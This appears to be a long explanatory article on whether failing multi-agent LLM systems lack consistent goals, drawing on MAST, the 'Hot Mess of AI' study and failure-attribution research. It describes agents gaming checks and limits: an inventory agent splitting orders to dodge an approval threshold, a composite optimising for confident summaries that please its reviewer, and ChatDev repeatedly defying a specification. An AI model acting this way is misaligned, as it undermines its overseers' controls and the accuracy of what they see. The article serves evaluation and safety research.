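# Does poor performance by a group of AI agents show that the group has no consistent goals?

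## What is the difference between failing at a task and having no consistent goal?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. Each agent is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and exchange messages. Companies have begun to give such groups work that used to pass between departments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that processes new employees and must coordinate with other agents that open computer accounts and set up payroll.

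Failing at a task is different from having no consistent goal, and either can occur without the other. Groups of AI agents often do their work badly. Agents lose information as they pass it along, or talk in circles, and the job comes out wrong or never finishes. These failures can seem reassuring, but a group's inability to organise itself well enough to tidy a database does not show that it lacks the steady purpose that serious harm would take.

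Suppose a company wants to remove duplicate records from its customer database. A manager agent divides the work among other agents. One worker agent finds records that describe the same customer, a second merges them, and a reviewer agent checks the result and approves it or sends it back. Reid and colleagues list this layout, a central orchestrator with specialised delegates, among the standard ones. A composite is any system in which several AI agents or services work together through some arrangement of roles and messages, and each agent or service inside it is a component.

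The composite's assigned goal is the task its users or designers gave it, here a database without duplicates. Its effective aim is the outcome it persistently works towards, across runs and around obstacles. The two can differ. For example, if the reviewer tends to approve any result that has a confident summary, and the manager tells the workers to do more of whatever was approved last time, then over many runs the composite will increasingly produce confident summaries, whatever the state of the records. If someone blocks one way of producing them, the workers will probably find another. Nobody assigned that goal, and it isn't in the instructions of any of the four components.

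The word "aim" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner wishes. Reid and colleagues similarly caution that by "plan" they mean only that a model produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

Execution failure means falling short of a goal through error, lost information or poor coordination. The second worker merges two different customers who happen to share a name, or it never receives the first worker's list. Goal incoherence means that no single consistent set of aims explains the system's choices. A composite that deletes duplicates on Monday and restores them on Tuesday, with no change in the data or the request, is a candidate, even if it does both jobs flawlessly. (Hägele and co-authors introduced a measure with a similar name in 2026, the share of a system's total error that comes from variation between runs. The term error-incoherence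 keeps that measure apart from goal incoherence.)

### Aims that no component holds

Philosophers of group agency explain more exactly how a group, like the confident-summary composite, can hold a position that none of its members holds. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed much of this account. According to the critical notice *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), their book *Group Agency* gives a central role to the aggregation of judgements, meaning the rules by which a group turns its members' views into a view of its own.

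List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an agent: having states that represent how things are, having states that encode how one would like things to be, and being able to act on one's environment in line with both. List thinks firms, courts and states can meet these conditions, and suggests thinking of them as AI systems that run on social hardware. A group whose members quarrel can still be an agent if observers need to treat it as one to explain what it does. Coordination alone does not make a group an agent. When workers go on strike together, for example, List locates the agency in the individual workers. Having an effective aim is less demanding than meeting List's three conditions, since it requires only that behaviour keep pushing towards an outcome.

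Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* uses a court case to show how a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
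| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Every judge reasons correctly from their own findings, yet a majority rejects each ground for a retrial while a majority favours a retrial. The appellant gets a new trial if the court votes directly on whether to grant one, but not if it votes on each ground and applies the law to the results. The second procedure at least keeps the court's position consistent.

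In a variant of this case, three reviewers in the database composite check for three possible defects, any one of which should block the release of the cleaned database. Each reviewer finds a different defect, so each of them, asked alone, would block the release. But the composite votes on each defect separately. Each finding is outvoted two to one, so the composite releases the database. It will do so whenever the same pattern of findings recurs, and someone who had read only the reviewers' individual opinions would have predicted the opposite. List notes that in extreme cases no member shares the group's attitude on a question, and that such attitudes may then guide what the group does. A verdict on one release is not yet an aim, but a composite that applied this rule to every release would have a standing tendency that no component endorses.

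### Four combinations

Execution can be good or poor, and aims can be consistent or inconsistent, which gives four kinds of composite.

| | Consistent aims | Inconsistent aims |
|---|---|---|
| Good execution | The composite merges the duplicates on every run. When the database server goes down, it waits and resumes. | The composite chooses deletion over archiving, archiving over flagging, and flagging over deletion, and carries out each choice perfectly. |
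| Poor execution | The composite crashes on every run, each time for a different reason, and each time the manager reassigns the work and tries again to merge the duplicates. | One worker removes records for the sake of tidiness, the other restores them for the sake of completeness, and both corrupt some of the files they touch. |

The lower right case combines several problems that Reid and colleagues describe. They warn of conversational loops that derail a task, and of "mixed motive" situations, where agents each pursue a sensible objective but together produce a poor result. They say such situations can arise even when one organisation controls all the agents.

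An evaluator who records only whether the database ended up clean gives both composites in the bottom row a zero, even though one kept returning to the merge after each setback and the other worked against itself. To tell them apart, the evaluator must look at the sequence of actions, and probably at several sequences under different conditions, because a composite that tries a new route to the same outcome after each obstacle gives much better evidence of a goal than one that merely repeats itself.

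### A group that prefers in a circle

Good execution with inconsistent aims is the least intuitive of the four cases, so consider an example. The composite has to decide what happens to a duplicate record after the merge. It can delete the record (option A), move it to an archive (option B), or leave it in place with a flag (option C). The manager asks the two workers and the reviewer to choose between two options at a time, and the majority decides.

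| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | A | B | C |
| Worker 2 | B | C | A |
| Reviewer | C | A | B |

Each of these rankings is consistent on its own. Worker 1 and the reviewer prefer A to B, both workers prefer B to C, and worker 2 and the reviewer prefer C to A. By majority vote, the group therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. After each vote, the components carry out the winning option without error. This cycle of preferences is called Condorcet's paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it with the same three rotated rankings.

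An agent with consistent aims can, in principle, attach a number to each outcome, its utility, and always pick the outcome with the higher number. For this group the numbers would have to satisfy

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

so that A's number would exceed itself. No such numbers exist. The practical cost appears when the choices come one after another. A record sits in the database with a flag. The group prefers the archive to the flag, so it archives the record. It prefers deletion to the archive, so it deletes the record. It prefers the flag to deletion, so it recovers the record from a backup and flags it. The composite has done three pieces of flawless work and stands where it began.

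Because the group's preferences form a cycle, the order of votes determines the result if the manager picks a single answer by knockout, in which two options meet and the winner meets the third. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A. If C and A go first, C wins and then loses to B. The option that sits out the first round always wins, so a manager that always opens with B against C will get A, deletion, every time, even though the group has no consistent ranking. An observer who saw only the outcomes would conclude, with some reason, that the composite has a firm policy of deleting records, because the fixed order of votes makes its choices consistent. Whether a composite counts as consistent depends on its whole procedure, so we can conclude little from disagreement among its components.

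Designers cannot remove the difficulty just by choosing a better voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining the rankings of two or more individuals over three or more options satisfies five plausible conditions at once. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, is one of the methods that avoid the cycle, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a group's choice between two options should depend only on how the members rank those two. In the example, with two points for a first place and one for a second, every option scores three, so the result is a tie. Giving one component the final say also removes the cycle, but the composite then simply adopts that component's ranking.

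The voting example does not show how often real composites choose in circles. It requires three components with sharply different rankings, and components that run on the same underlying model may well rank the options alike. Two of the dangers that Reid and colleagues list come from agents being too similar: agents built on similar models can share weaknesses, and agents can reinforce one another's errors until they reach a false consensus.

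### From failure to safety in three steps

Written out, the reassuring thought about clumsy composites runs as follows.

1. Composites often fail at the tasks people give them.
2. This failure shows that their aims are inconsistent.
3. Systems with inconsistent aims are less dangerous than systems with consistent ones.

If all three steps hold, poor performance is good news about danger. The full chain is a reading that studies of failing composites invite, and none of the authors named so far argues for it. There is plenty of material behind step 1, including MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, a list of 14 kinds of failure that Cemri and co-authors published in 2025. **Step 2 is the one most in dispute.**

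Step 2 goes wrong partly by reversing an implication. List holds that group agents and AI systems must satisfy certain conditions of rationality, at the level of the whole, to function well. If he is right, composites with inconsistent aims will tend to fail. But failure does not show that a composite's aims are inconsistent, because dropped messages, weak components, hard tasks and a steady aim at the wrong thing also cause failure. The composite that works towards confident summaries has a consistent aim, but it will repeatedly fail to clean the database.

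Failure could still be evidence of inconsistency without proving it. Its strength as evidence depends on how often composites with consistent aims fail, which cannot be worked out from a count of failures alone. In an invented example, half of all composites have inconsistent aims and fail nine tasks in ten, while the other half have consistent aims and fail six in ten. One observed failure then raises the probability of inconsistency from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the consistent ones failed only one task in ten, the same observation would raise it to 90%.

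A mark of "failed" on one task also cannot show that an agent's goals are inconsistent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Drexler (2019) discusses in *Reframing Superintelligence*, states that an agent whose choices meet a set of reasonable conditions must act to maximise the expected value of some utility function. To violate those conditions, an agent has to make choices that fit no possible utility function. Drexler observes that an agent that takes no actions satisfies the conditions, and so does any agent that acts only once, because a single act cannot conflict with anything. Exposing a cycle like the one between A, B and C takes several connected choices, which the mark does not record, although the full log of the run might.

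Drexler's report is also the best place to see why people hope that composites lack unified goals. Many earlier writers on advanced AI imagined a single agent that plans ahead and maximises some broad utility function. They feared that almost any such function would give the agent reasons to gather resources and expand its own abilities. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different picture called comprehensive AI services, in which general intelligence comes from many services that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services. He argued that a collection of capable rational agents "need not maximize any utility function at all", contrary to the common assumption that any such collection would act as one big agent.

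Drexler gave several reasons. There is no canonical way to add up the utilities of different agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can interact in ways that leave all of them worse off than they could have been. Designers can set services to compete or to criticise each other's proposals, and this friction is useful to the client. A person can consult one service or its competitor, a choice that disappears if we treat the collection as a single entity. Drexler also thought designers could cleanly avoid collusion, since a service that works as a fixed function, such as a translator, cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another agent's purpose. This last argument applies only partly to the composites described above, whose components keep memories and send each other messages.

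Drexler's argument gives some support to a claim similar to step 3, because he thinks that a world of services offers more ways to manage very capable AI. It doesn't support step 2, because the services he describes are supposed to work extremely well without a unified goal. He also argues only that very capable AI need not take the form of a single agent. He grants that people could combine services into a system that behaves as one, and writes that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "must be a real concern".

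Step 3 also has weaknesses. The voting composite deletes the record at one point in its cycle, and a record without a backup cannot be recovered. Even if inconsistent aims did make a system safer, they would not prevent harm caused directly by bad execution. Reid and colleagues think that most of the risk organisations now face from AI agents stems from insufficient capability. Human organisations can also cause harm through bad execution. List describes the sinking of the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures. List uses the case to ask who bears responsibility when an organisation causes harm, but it also illustrates how an organisation can fail without lacking a consistent goal. The company presumably had a steady enough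 aim, which was to run ferries, and the sinking was not part of that aim.

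## What have studies of failing multi-agent systems recorded?

Much of the later research on failing composites starts from MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They gathered 1,642 traces, each a full record of the messages and actions in one run, from seven open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, agents with job titles such as chief executive talk to each other and produce a small program. In HyperAgent, a planner directs other agents that search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor sends instructions to agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify.

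The researchers count a run as a failure if the system "does not achieve the intended task objectives". By this standard, AG2, a general framework for building agents, failed on 41% of its olympiad problems, the AppWorld system failed on 86.7% of its tasks, and the others fell in between. These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks, with tasks picked to match each system's intended use. The agents also ran on models released in 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a composite fails in late 2026.

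The definition covers only the assigned goal, so failure rates alone can't show whether a composite's aims are consistent. The reasons for the failures matter more to that question than their number, and MAST is an attempt to classify those reasons.

### How the researchers labelled the failures

To build the taxonomy, six annotators read about 150 traces from five of the frameworks. They labeled each problem they found, compared new labels with old ones, and stopped when further traces produced nothing new. Social scientists use this method, called grounded theory, to derive categories from data without a hypothesis to test. Traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent over 20 hours on the work. If the annotators split the traces evenly and spent about 20 hours each, they had roughly 48 minutes per trace, which is too little to read 15,000 lines closely.

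Three of the annotators then checked whether they could apply the labels in the same way. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between annotators with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first round of checks, on five traces, gave a kappa of only 0.24. The annotators rewrote definitions, merged some labels, split others, and tried again on new traces. After three rounds and 15 traces, kappa was 0.88. If a certain kind of failure is absent from 90% of traces, two annotators who randomly answer "absent" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of traces. In that case, a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to agreement on about 86% of traces, and a kappa of 0.88 to about 98%.

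The 1,642 traces were too many to read by hand, so the researchers used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to label them. Its labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77. On two systems that the researchers had set aside while building the taxonomy, agreement was 0.79.

These are good scores, but they measure how consistently annotators apply the labels. Annotators could agree on every label even if the labels described only the symptoms of a failure and not its cause.

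### Three categories and their shares

MAST's 14 kinds of failure, or modes, fall into three categories. The shares below are from the October 2025 version, alongside the category shares from the April 2025 version.

| Category | October 2025 | April 2025 | Most frequent modes, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | 41.77% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
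| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | 36.94% | Reasoning that does not match action (13.2%), task derailment (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | 21.30% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages in the table are shares of all the failures recorded, so they add up to 100. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of those failures, but the share of runs that repeated a step may be different because one run can receive several labels. Successful runs also received labels, since a group of agents can repeat itself, skip a check and still deliver a working program.

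**People often repeat the April figures, which rest on far fewer traces.** For example, Augment Code's *why multi agent llm systems fail and how to fix them* attributes the shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% to "1,600+ execution traces", but they come from a little over 200. The April version also gave different shares for the categories in a diagram of the research method: 37.17%, 31.41% and 31.41%. The ranking of the categories in the table did not change between versions, but some individual modes moved a lot. Failing to ask for clarification, for instance, fell from 11.65% to 6.8%. Shares like these aren't constants, because they depend on which systems and tasks went into the sample.

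### Labels that sound like aims

Four of the 14 failure modes together make up about a third of all recorded failures: disobeying the task specification, task derailment, withholding information, and reasoning that does not match action. The examples of these modes are more ordinary than their names, which sound like descriptions of what the agents want.

Take the withholding of information. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor asked the agent that operates a phone app to log in, but with a username in the wrong format. The phone agent had access to the right format in the app's documentation and never passed it on. The supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and so did the task. If a human employee did this, a colleague might suspect sabotage, or might just think that the employee wasn't paying attention. The label covers both cases. (It is also rare, at under 1% of recorded failures.)

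The researchers' example of disobedience is harder to dismiss. They asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and the agents wrote a program that drew on a fixed list of words. When the researchers explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev produced one again. Repeating a deviation after someone has tried to block it is one sign of an effective aim. But many simple Wordle clones probably use a fixed list, and a model that learned from public code will tend to reproduce the usual solution. The disobedience label means only that the program did not match the request, so it does not show which explanation is right. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the task and see whether the group took extra steps to keep the list.

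Reasoning that does not match action, the most frequent of the four, could suggest a hidden motive. In the previous section's database composite, a worker agent might write "these two records describe different customers" and then merge them. Something in the composite may reward merging. But the mismatch could also occur without a motive, because a language model writes its reasoning and then its action, and nothing forces the action to follow from the reasoning. Task derailment is ambiguous in the same way. A worker that leaves its task to reformat phone numbers has derailed, whether it does so at random or would do so on every run.

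The name of the second category is easy to misread. In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means that a system has goals its designers did not intend, but MAST uses "inter-agent misalignment" to mean that agents failed to coordinate. Its six modes include restarting a conversation for no reason and ignoring another agent's input, and none of them is a conflict of goals. However, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises the category as including "conflicting objectives", where MAST has "conflicting behaviors", and Augment Code also lists conflicting objectives. Changing "behaviors" to "objectives" turns an observation about what agents did into a claim about what they were trying to do, which the annotators never tested.

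MAST's labels record how a run went wrong, but not whether the deviations served another goal. Finding that out would require comparing runs, and the annotators labelled one trace at a time.

Some failures involve so little choice that they are hardly evidence about a group's goals. *MASLab* (2025), which brings many multi-agent methods into one codebase, examined the error logs of a system called AgentVerse. At one step, AgentVerse prompts a language model to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. When the model got the format wrong, the system produced no final answer. Format errors made up about 22% of failures on a set of hard science questions and about 57% on a set of mathematics problems. AgentVerse was an outlier and ran on a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, but *MASLab* reports similar trouble in two other systems. A benchmark score would combine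 these failures with those in which the agents reasoned their way to a wrong answer.

### Repairing ChatDev without changing the model

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, and these experiments provide more evidence about causes than the labels do. The original system succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%).

One repair was to rewrite the agents' roles. In the original system, the agent acting as chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. Under the new instructions, only the more senior agent could end a conversation. The system then succeeded on 11 tasks, and its success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points.

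The other repair changed the workflow. ChatDev originally moved in one direction, from design to code to review. The new version repeated these stages until the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had dealt with the reviewers' complaints, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. It completed 13 tasks, and its success rate was 15.6 points higher than the original's.

Thirty-two tasks is a small sample. If the new workflow made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least five tasks in either direction about one time in five, treating the two sets of results as independent samples. The result is suggestive, and a test on several hundred tasks would be useful.

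Taken at face value, the result means that some of ChatDev's failures came from its organisation. The model and the requests stayed the same. The changes were to who could end a discussion and whether unfinished work went back for another round. Attributing the original 75% failure rate to confused aims would require explaining why a rule about ending conversations would make those aims clearer.

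However, a new workflow could make the composite's aims more consistent as well as improve its work, as with the order of votes in the previous section. The success rate would rise whether or not the aims became more consistent, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

The repairs are a reason to be less reassured by clumsy composites. If poor organisation holds a composite back, its developers can make it more capable by rewriting instructions and rearranging stages, without waiting for a better model. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures in their taxonomy. They compare composites to human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are highly skilled. They also stress that their own repairs had limited effect, and the best version of ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 tasks.

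### Failing incompetently and failing competently

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, make a distinction that MAST does not. They separate agents that are "failing incompetently", which are unreliable, from agents that "fail competently", which pursue their individual goals well but together produce a bad result.

Their example of competent failure concerns purchasing in a retail company. An inventory agent must keep goods in stock. A cash-flow agent must keep the company from tying up too much money in those goods, so it requires approval for orders above a threshold. The inventory agent responds by splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999, just under the threshold, and marking orders as "critical". Both agents now hit their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and gets many fragmented orders.

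In a failure study, an evaluator would record this case as a failure if they scored the composite on the company's profits, but as two successes if they scored each agent on its own target. An annotator using MAST's list would struggle to classify it, because no agent lost information, repeated a step or disobeyed its instructions. The case is a much better candidate for an effective aim than the phone agent's failed logins, because the inventory agent behaves steadily and gets around an obstacle.

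Reid and colleagues suggest detecting this kind of failure by simulating several months of purchasing. A language model would classify each change to an order as collaborative, adversarial or an attempt to game the rules, while the assessor tracked each agent's score alongside the company's profits. The warning sign would be a rise in split orders while both agents' scores stay level. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that an investigator would have to record a pattern over many decisions and compare it with what each agent stands to gain.

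*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly separates risks that arise when agents competently pursue their objectives from risks that arise through incompetence or vulnerability. It then sorts the first kind by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or opposed, and by whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete. Using this scheme requires knowing the agents' objectives. MAST's annotators needed only the trace, which is why their labels are far easier to apply but show little about the agents' aims.

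MAST has no label for competent failure, so it would give the impression that composites nearly always fail incompetently even if competent failure were common. The examples do read that way, and the impression is probably accurate for the systems in the sample, but we can't conclude from MAST that it is true of composites in general.

### Judges disagree about the cause

If researchers could reliably identify what caused each failure, they might be able to separate the accidents from the rest. Several papers from 2026 work on this problem, called failure attribution, which involves using the trace of a failed run to find the agent and the step responsible. They mainly study how well an automated judge can find the error, and do not provide a new count of how often composites built on the latest models fail.

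Automated judges are not yet good at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a language model that screens the logs directly. On the hand-crafted part of the test data, the model matched the reference answer for the agent in 53.45% of cases and for the decisive step in 18.97%. On the algorithm-generated part, the figures were 42.06% and 29.35%. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) also describes the accuracy of even state-of-the-art reasoning models on this task as limited.

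This is consistent with the kappa of 0.77 for MAST's automated annotator. The annotator's task was to detect whether a kind of failure occurred anywhere in a trace, while attribution requires identifying which event, among thousands of lines, made the run fail. Noticing that nobody checked the code is much easier than establishing that the missing check caused the program to fail.

More elaborate judges do better, but they rely on assumptions. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tested two methods that use a model of how errors spread or of which agents depend on which. Both became less accurate at identifying the responsible agent on some of the longer traces. The paper suggests this is because such methods can miss patterns that their structure does not represent. A judge built to trace accidents through a chain of messages might miss a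 deliberate pattern for the same reason.

Some of the disagreement may come from the judges rather than from unclear causes. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examined the internals of models used as judges and found signs that they encode information about where a failure began but don't fully use it in their answers. The paper's remedy, grafting, changes how that information flows while the model writes its answer. If this holds up, automated attribution could improve quickly.

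Human categories of failure are unstable too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three of its own failure cases with the MAST taxonomy. Two matched MAST modes. In one of these, criticism from peers pushed a group of agents to drop a correct minority view, and in the other, later stages trusted an earlier stage's evidence without checking it. The third case, in which agents settled on a midpoint for the sake of consensus, fitted no single mode. The paper placed it closest to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently, but MAST defines mode 2.4 as withholding information. Combining the two papers' counts would therefore mix different kinds of failure.

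*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because failures can have several interacting causes. It examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to study how errors spread, but a causal claim would also require comparison with successful runs. If, hypothetically, agents ignored each other's messages in 40% of failed runs, that would mean little without knowing how often they did so in successful ones.

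Looking for a single cause of a failure also assumes that the system was otherwise aiming at success. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and criticises existing methods for often picking out minor deviations instead. This definition suits accidents. If the database composite fails because a message got lost, restoring the message rescues the run. But the composite from the previous section that works towards confident summaries whatever the state of the records will produce another misleading summary if one is corrected, so there may be no single action whose correction would save the run. Several unrelated errors in one run would have the same effect, so the absence of a decisive error is at best a hint that the composite is aiming at something else.

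## Do errors that vary from run to run show that a system has no stable aim?

MAST's annotators labelled one trace at a time, so they could not see whether a composite that failed twice had missed in the same direction both times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks at least 30 times each and measured how much of the error changed from one attempt to the next. This is the main attempt so far to measure whether AI systems fail consistently or erratically. **The researchers tested single models, not composites.**

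Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or on its fellowship programme. They wanted to know whether very capable AI will go wrong by steadily pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". If erratic errors do indicate the lack of a stable goal, many groups of agents that perform poorly probably lack one too.

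### Bias, variance and their ratio

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same over repeated runs, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. For squared errors, the total splits exactly:

Error = bias² + variance

Dividing the variance by the total gives the error-incoherence:

Error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means every run goes wrong in the same way, and a value of 1 means the runs are right on average and all of the error comes from variation between them.

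Suppose two systems each try to hit a target point on a line. System X always aims 3 units to the right of the target, and its attempts have a spread (standard deviation) of 4 units around where it aims. System Y aims at the target itself, with a spread of 5 units.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 9 | 16 | 25 | 0.64 |
| System Y | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

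Both systems have the same total error. Most of X's error is variance, yet X has a fixed wrong aim. An evaluator who knew only that variance made up 0.64 of X's error might call X a hot mess, but measuring the bias would reveal the wrong aim quite easily. After 30 attempts, the uncertainty in X's average position is about 4/√30, or 0.73 units, which is much smaller than the bias of 3 units.

The ratio also depends on the target the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator measures from the point X actually aims at, X's bias is zero, its total error is 16, and its error-incoherence rises to 1, although X behaves as before. The database composite works towards confident summaries, so an evaluator will find a large bias when measuring from a clean database but may find hardly any error when measuring from a confident summary.

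A bias doesn't always come from an aim, either. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high has a bias but no goal. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure, and he thinks a rock is too. A commenter replied that the researchers want to forecast the behaviour of very capable systems, so oddities in the least capable ones do not matter much. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it is less useful for the composites in the failure studies, some of which could not reliably format a list.

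### What the researchers ran

The researchers mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the open Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The work dates from the summer of 2025, so these models are now more than a year old.

| Test | What the model does | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | How close its answers came to the correct option |
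| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported problems in real software, over 500 tasks | Which automated tests the repaired code passed |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about matters such as its own survival or changes to its objectives | Agreement with the answer labelled as safe or, for free-text answers, how widely the answers scattered |

The researchers sampled 30 answers to each GPQA and MMLU question, 3 for each of 10 different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. When they took 100 samples per question on GPQA, their estimates averaged over all questions settled by about 30 samples, though the estimates for individual questions may not have.

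On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers asked the frontier models for a probability for each option, which let a model express doubt instead of guessing. They then used a version of the decomposition built on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

Error = D(correct answer, average of the runs) + mean of D(average of the runs, each run)

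The first term corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar patterns.

The coding tests are simpler to interpret because each one either passes or fails. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, so a single test's error-incoherence is its pass rate. A test that passes in 27 runs out of 30 scores 0.9, and a test that never passes scores 0.

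This makes the measure hard to use for judging danger. Suppose the database composite deletes the company's backups in 3 runs out of 30, by the same route each time. If an evaluator scores each run on whether the backups survive, the composite's error-incoherence is 0.9. The formula counts nine tenths of the error as variance because the deletions are infrequent, even though they always happen the same way. The published SWE-bench figures combine many tests and give more weight to those that fail more often, which makes this effect harder to see but doesn't remove it.

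### Longer attempts and larger models

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. The researchers sorted questions by the average length of the models' reasoning and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length in every setting, though at different rates. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence of the models and rose the most steeply. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, but the researchers chose this question because its answers varied so much.

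Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the trend. One commenter on RobertM's post thought the result trivially obvious because hard tasks produce more mistakes, and nothing about a hard task should make a model pursue a wrong goal more often. Hägele and colleagues also describe the link with difficulty as perhaps unsurprising. To hold difficulty fixed, they split the attempts at each question at their median length. The longer attempts were clearly more error-incoherent, while accuracy was about the same in both halves.

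This second comparison is much better evidence. It shows that answers vary more across longer attempts even when the question stays the same, but it doesn't show that a model pursues a goal less consistently as it thinks. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly reach only one or two of the options, whereas a long argument can reach any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more no matter which model produced them.

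Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones were less error-incoherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions they were about as error-incoherent as the smaller ones or slightly more so, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell more slowly for the hard ones. In an invented example, a larger model cuts bias² from 16 to 4 and variance from 9 to 6. Its total error drops from 25 to 10, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.36 to 0.6.

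The abstract emphasises the "several settings" in which larger models were more incoherent. RobertM objects that in most of the experiments on size, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew, and he thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. A commenter answers that the direction of the difference between frontier models varies by task, so the evidence does not clearly favour RobertM's reading either. In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between size and incoherence inconsistent, which seems right.

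Error-incoherence can also fall. Larger reasoning budgets reduced it slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, and averaging several answers reduced it more.

### A sound objective, badly executed

The researchers also trained small models of their own on a task with a single known objective, which was to find the lowest point of a mathematical bowl:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets the bowl's shape. The bowl curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, so it resembled a long, narrow valley. A conventional program moved downhill from 20,000 random starting points in steps of fixed length. The models, which had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, then learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, writing out the numbers digit by digit as a language model writes text.

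For the test, each model started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps on its own. Each step began where the previous one had ended, so early mistakes carried forward. The researchers then measured how far the final positions lay from the true lowest point. Larger models did better overall, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, so the larger models' remaining error was mostly variance.

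Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to follow it through a long sequence of actions. If so, the models with the highest error-incoherence also have the best aim. Their final positions scatter around a centre close to the lowest point, which shows a consistent aim with poor execution. Treating high error-incoherence as a sign of aimlessness would therefore rank these models in the wrong order. If the lowest point stood for a harmful outcome, the larger models would be the ones heading for it.

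RobertM objected that the small models in the experiment missed the correct point because they could not carry out the steps, not because they preferred another point, so their bias reveals little about misaligned goals. A commenter replied that the result is still evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimisers, though how strong this evidence is remains an open question. It is probably weak, because every training example came from a program walking towards the correct point, so the experiment had no obvious way to produce a model that competently pursued a wrong one.

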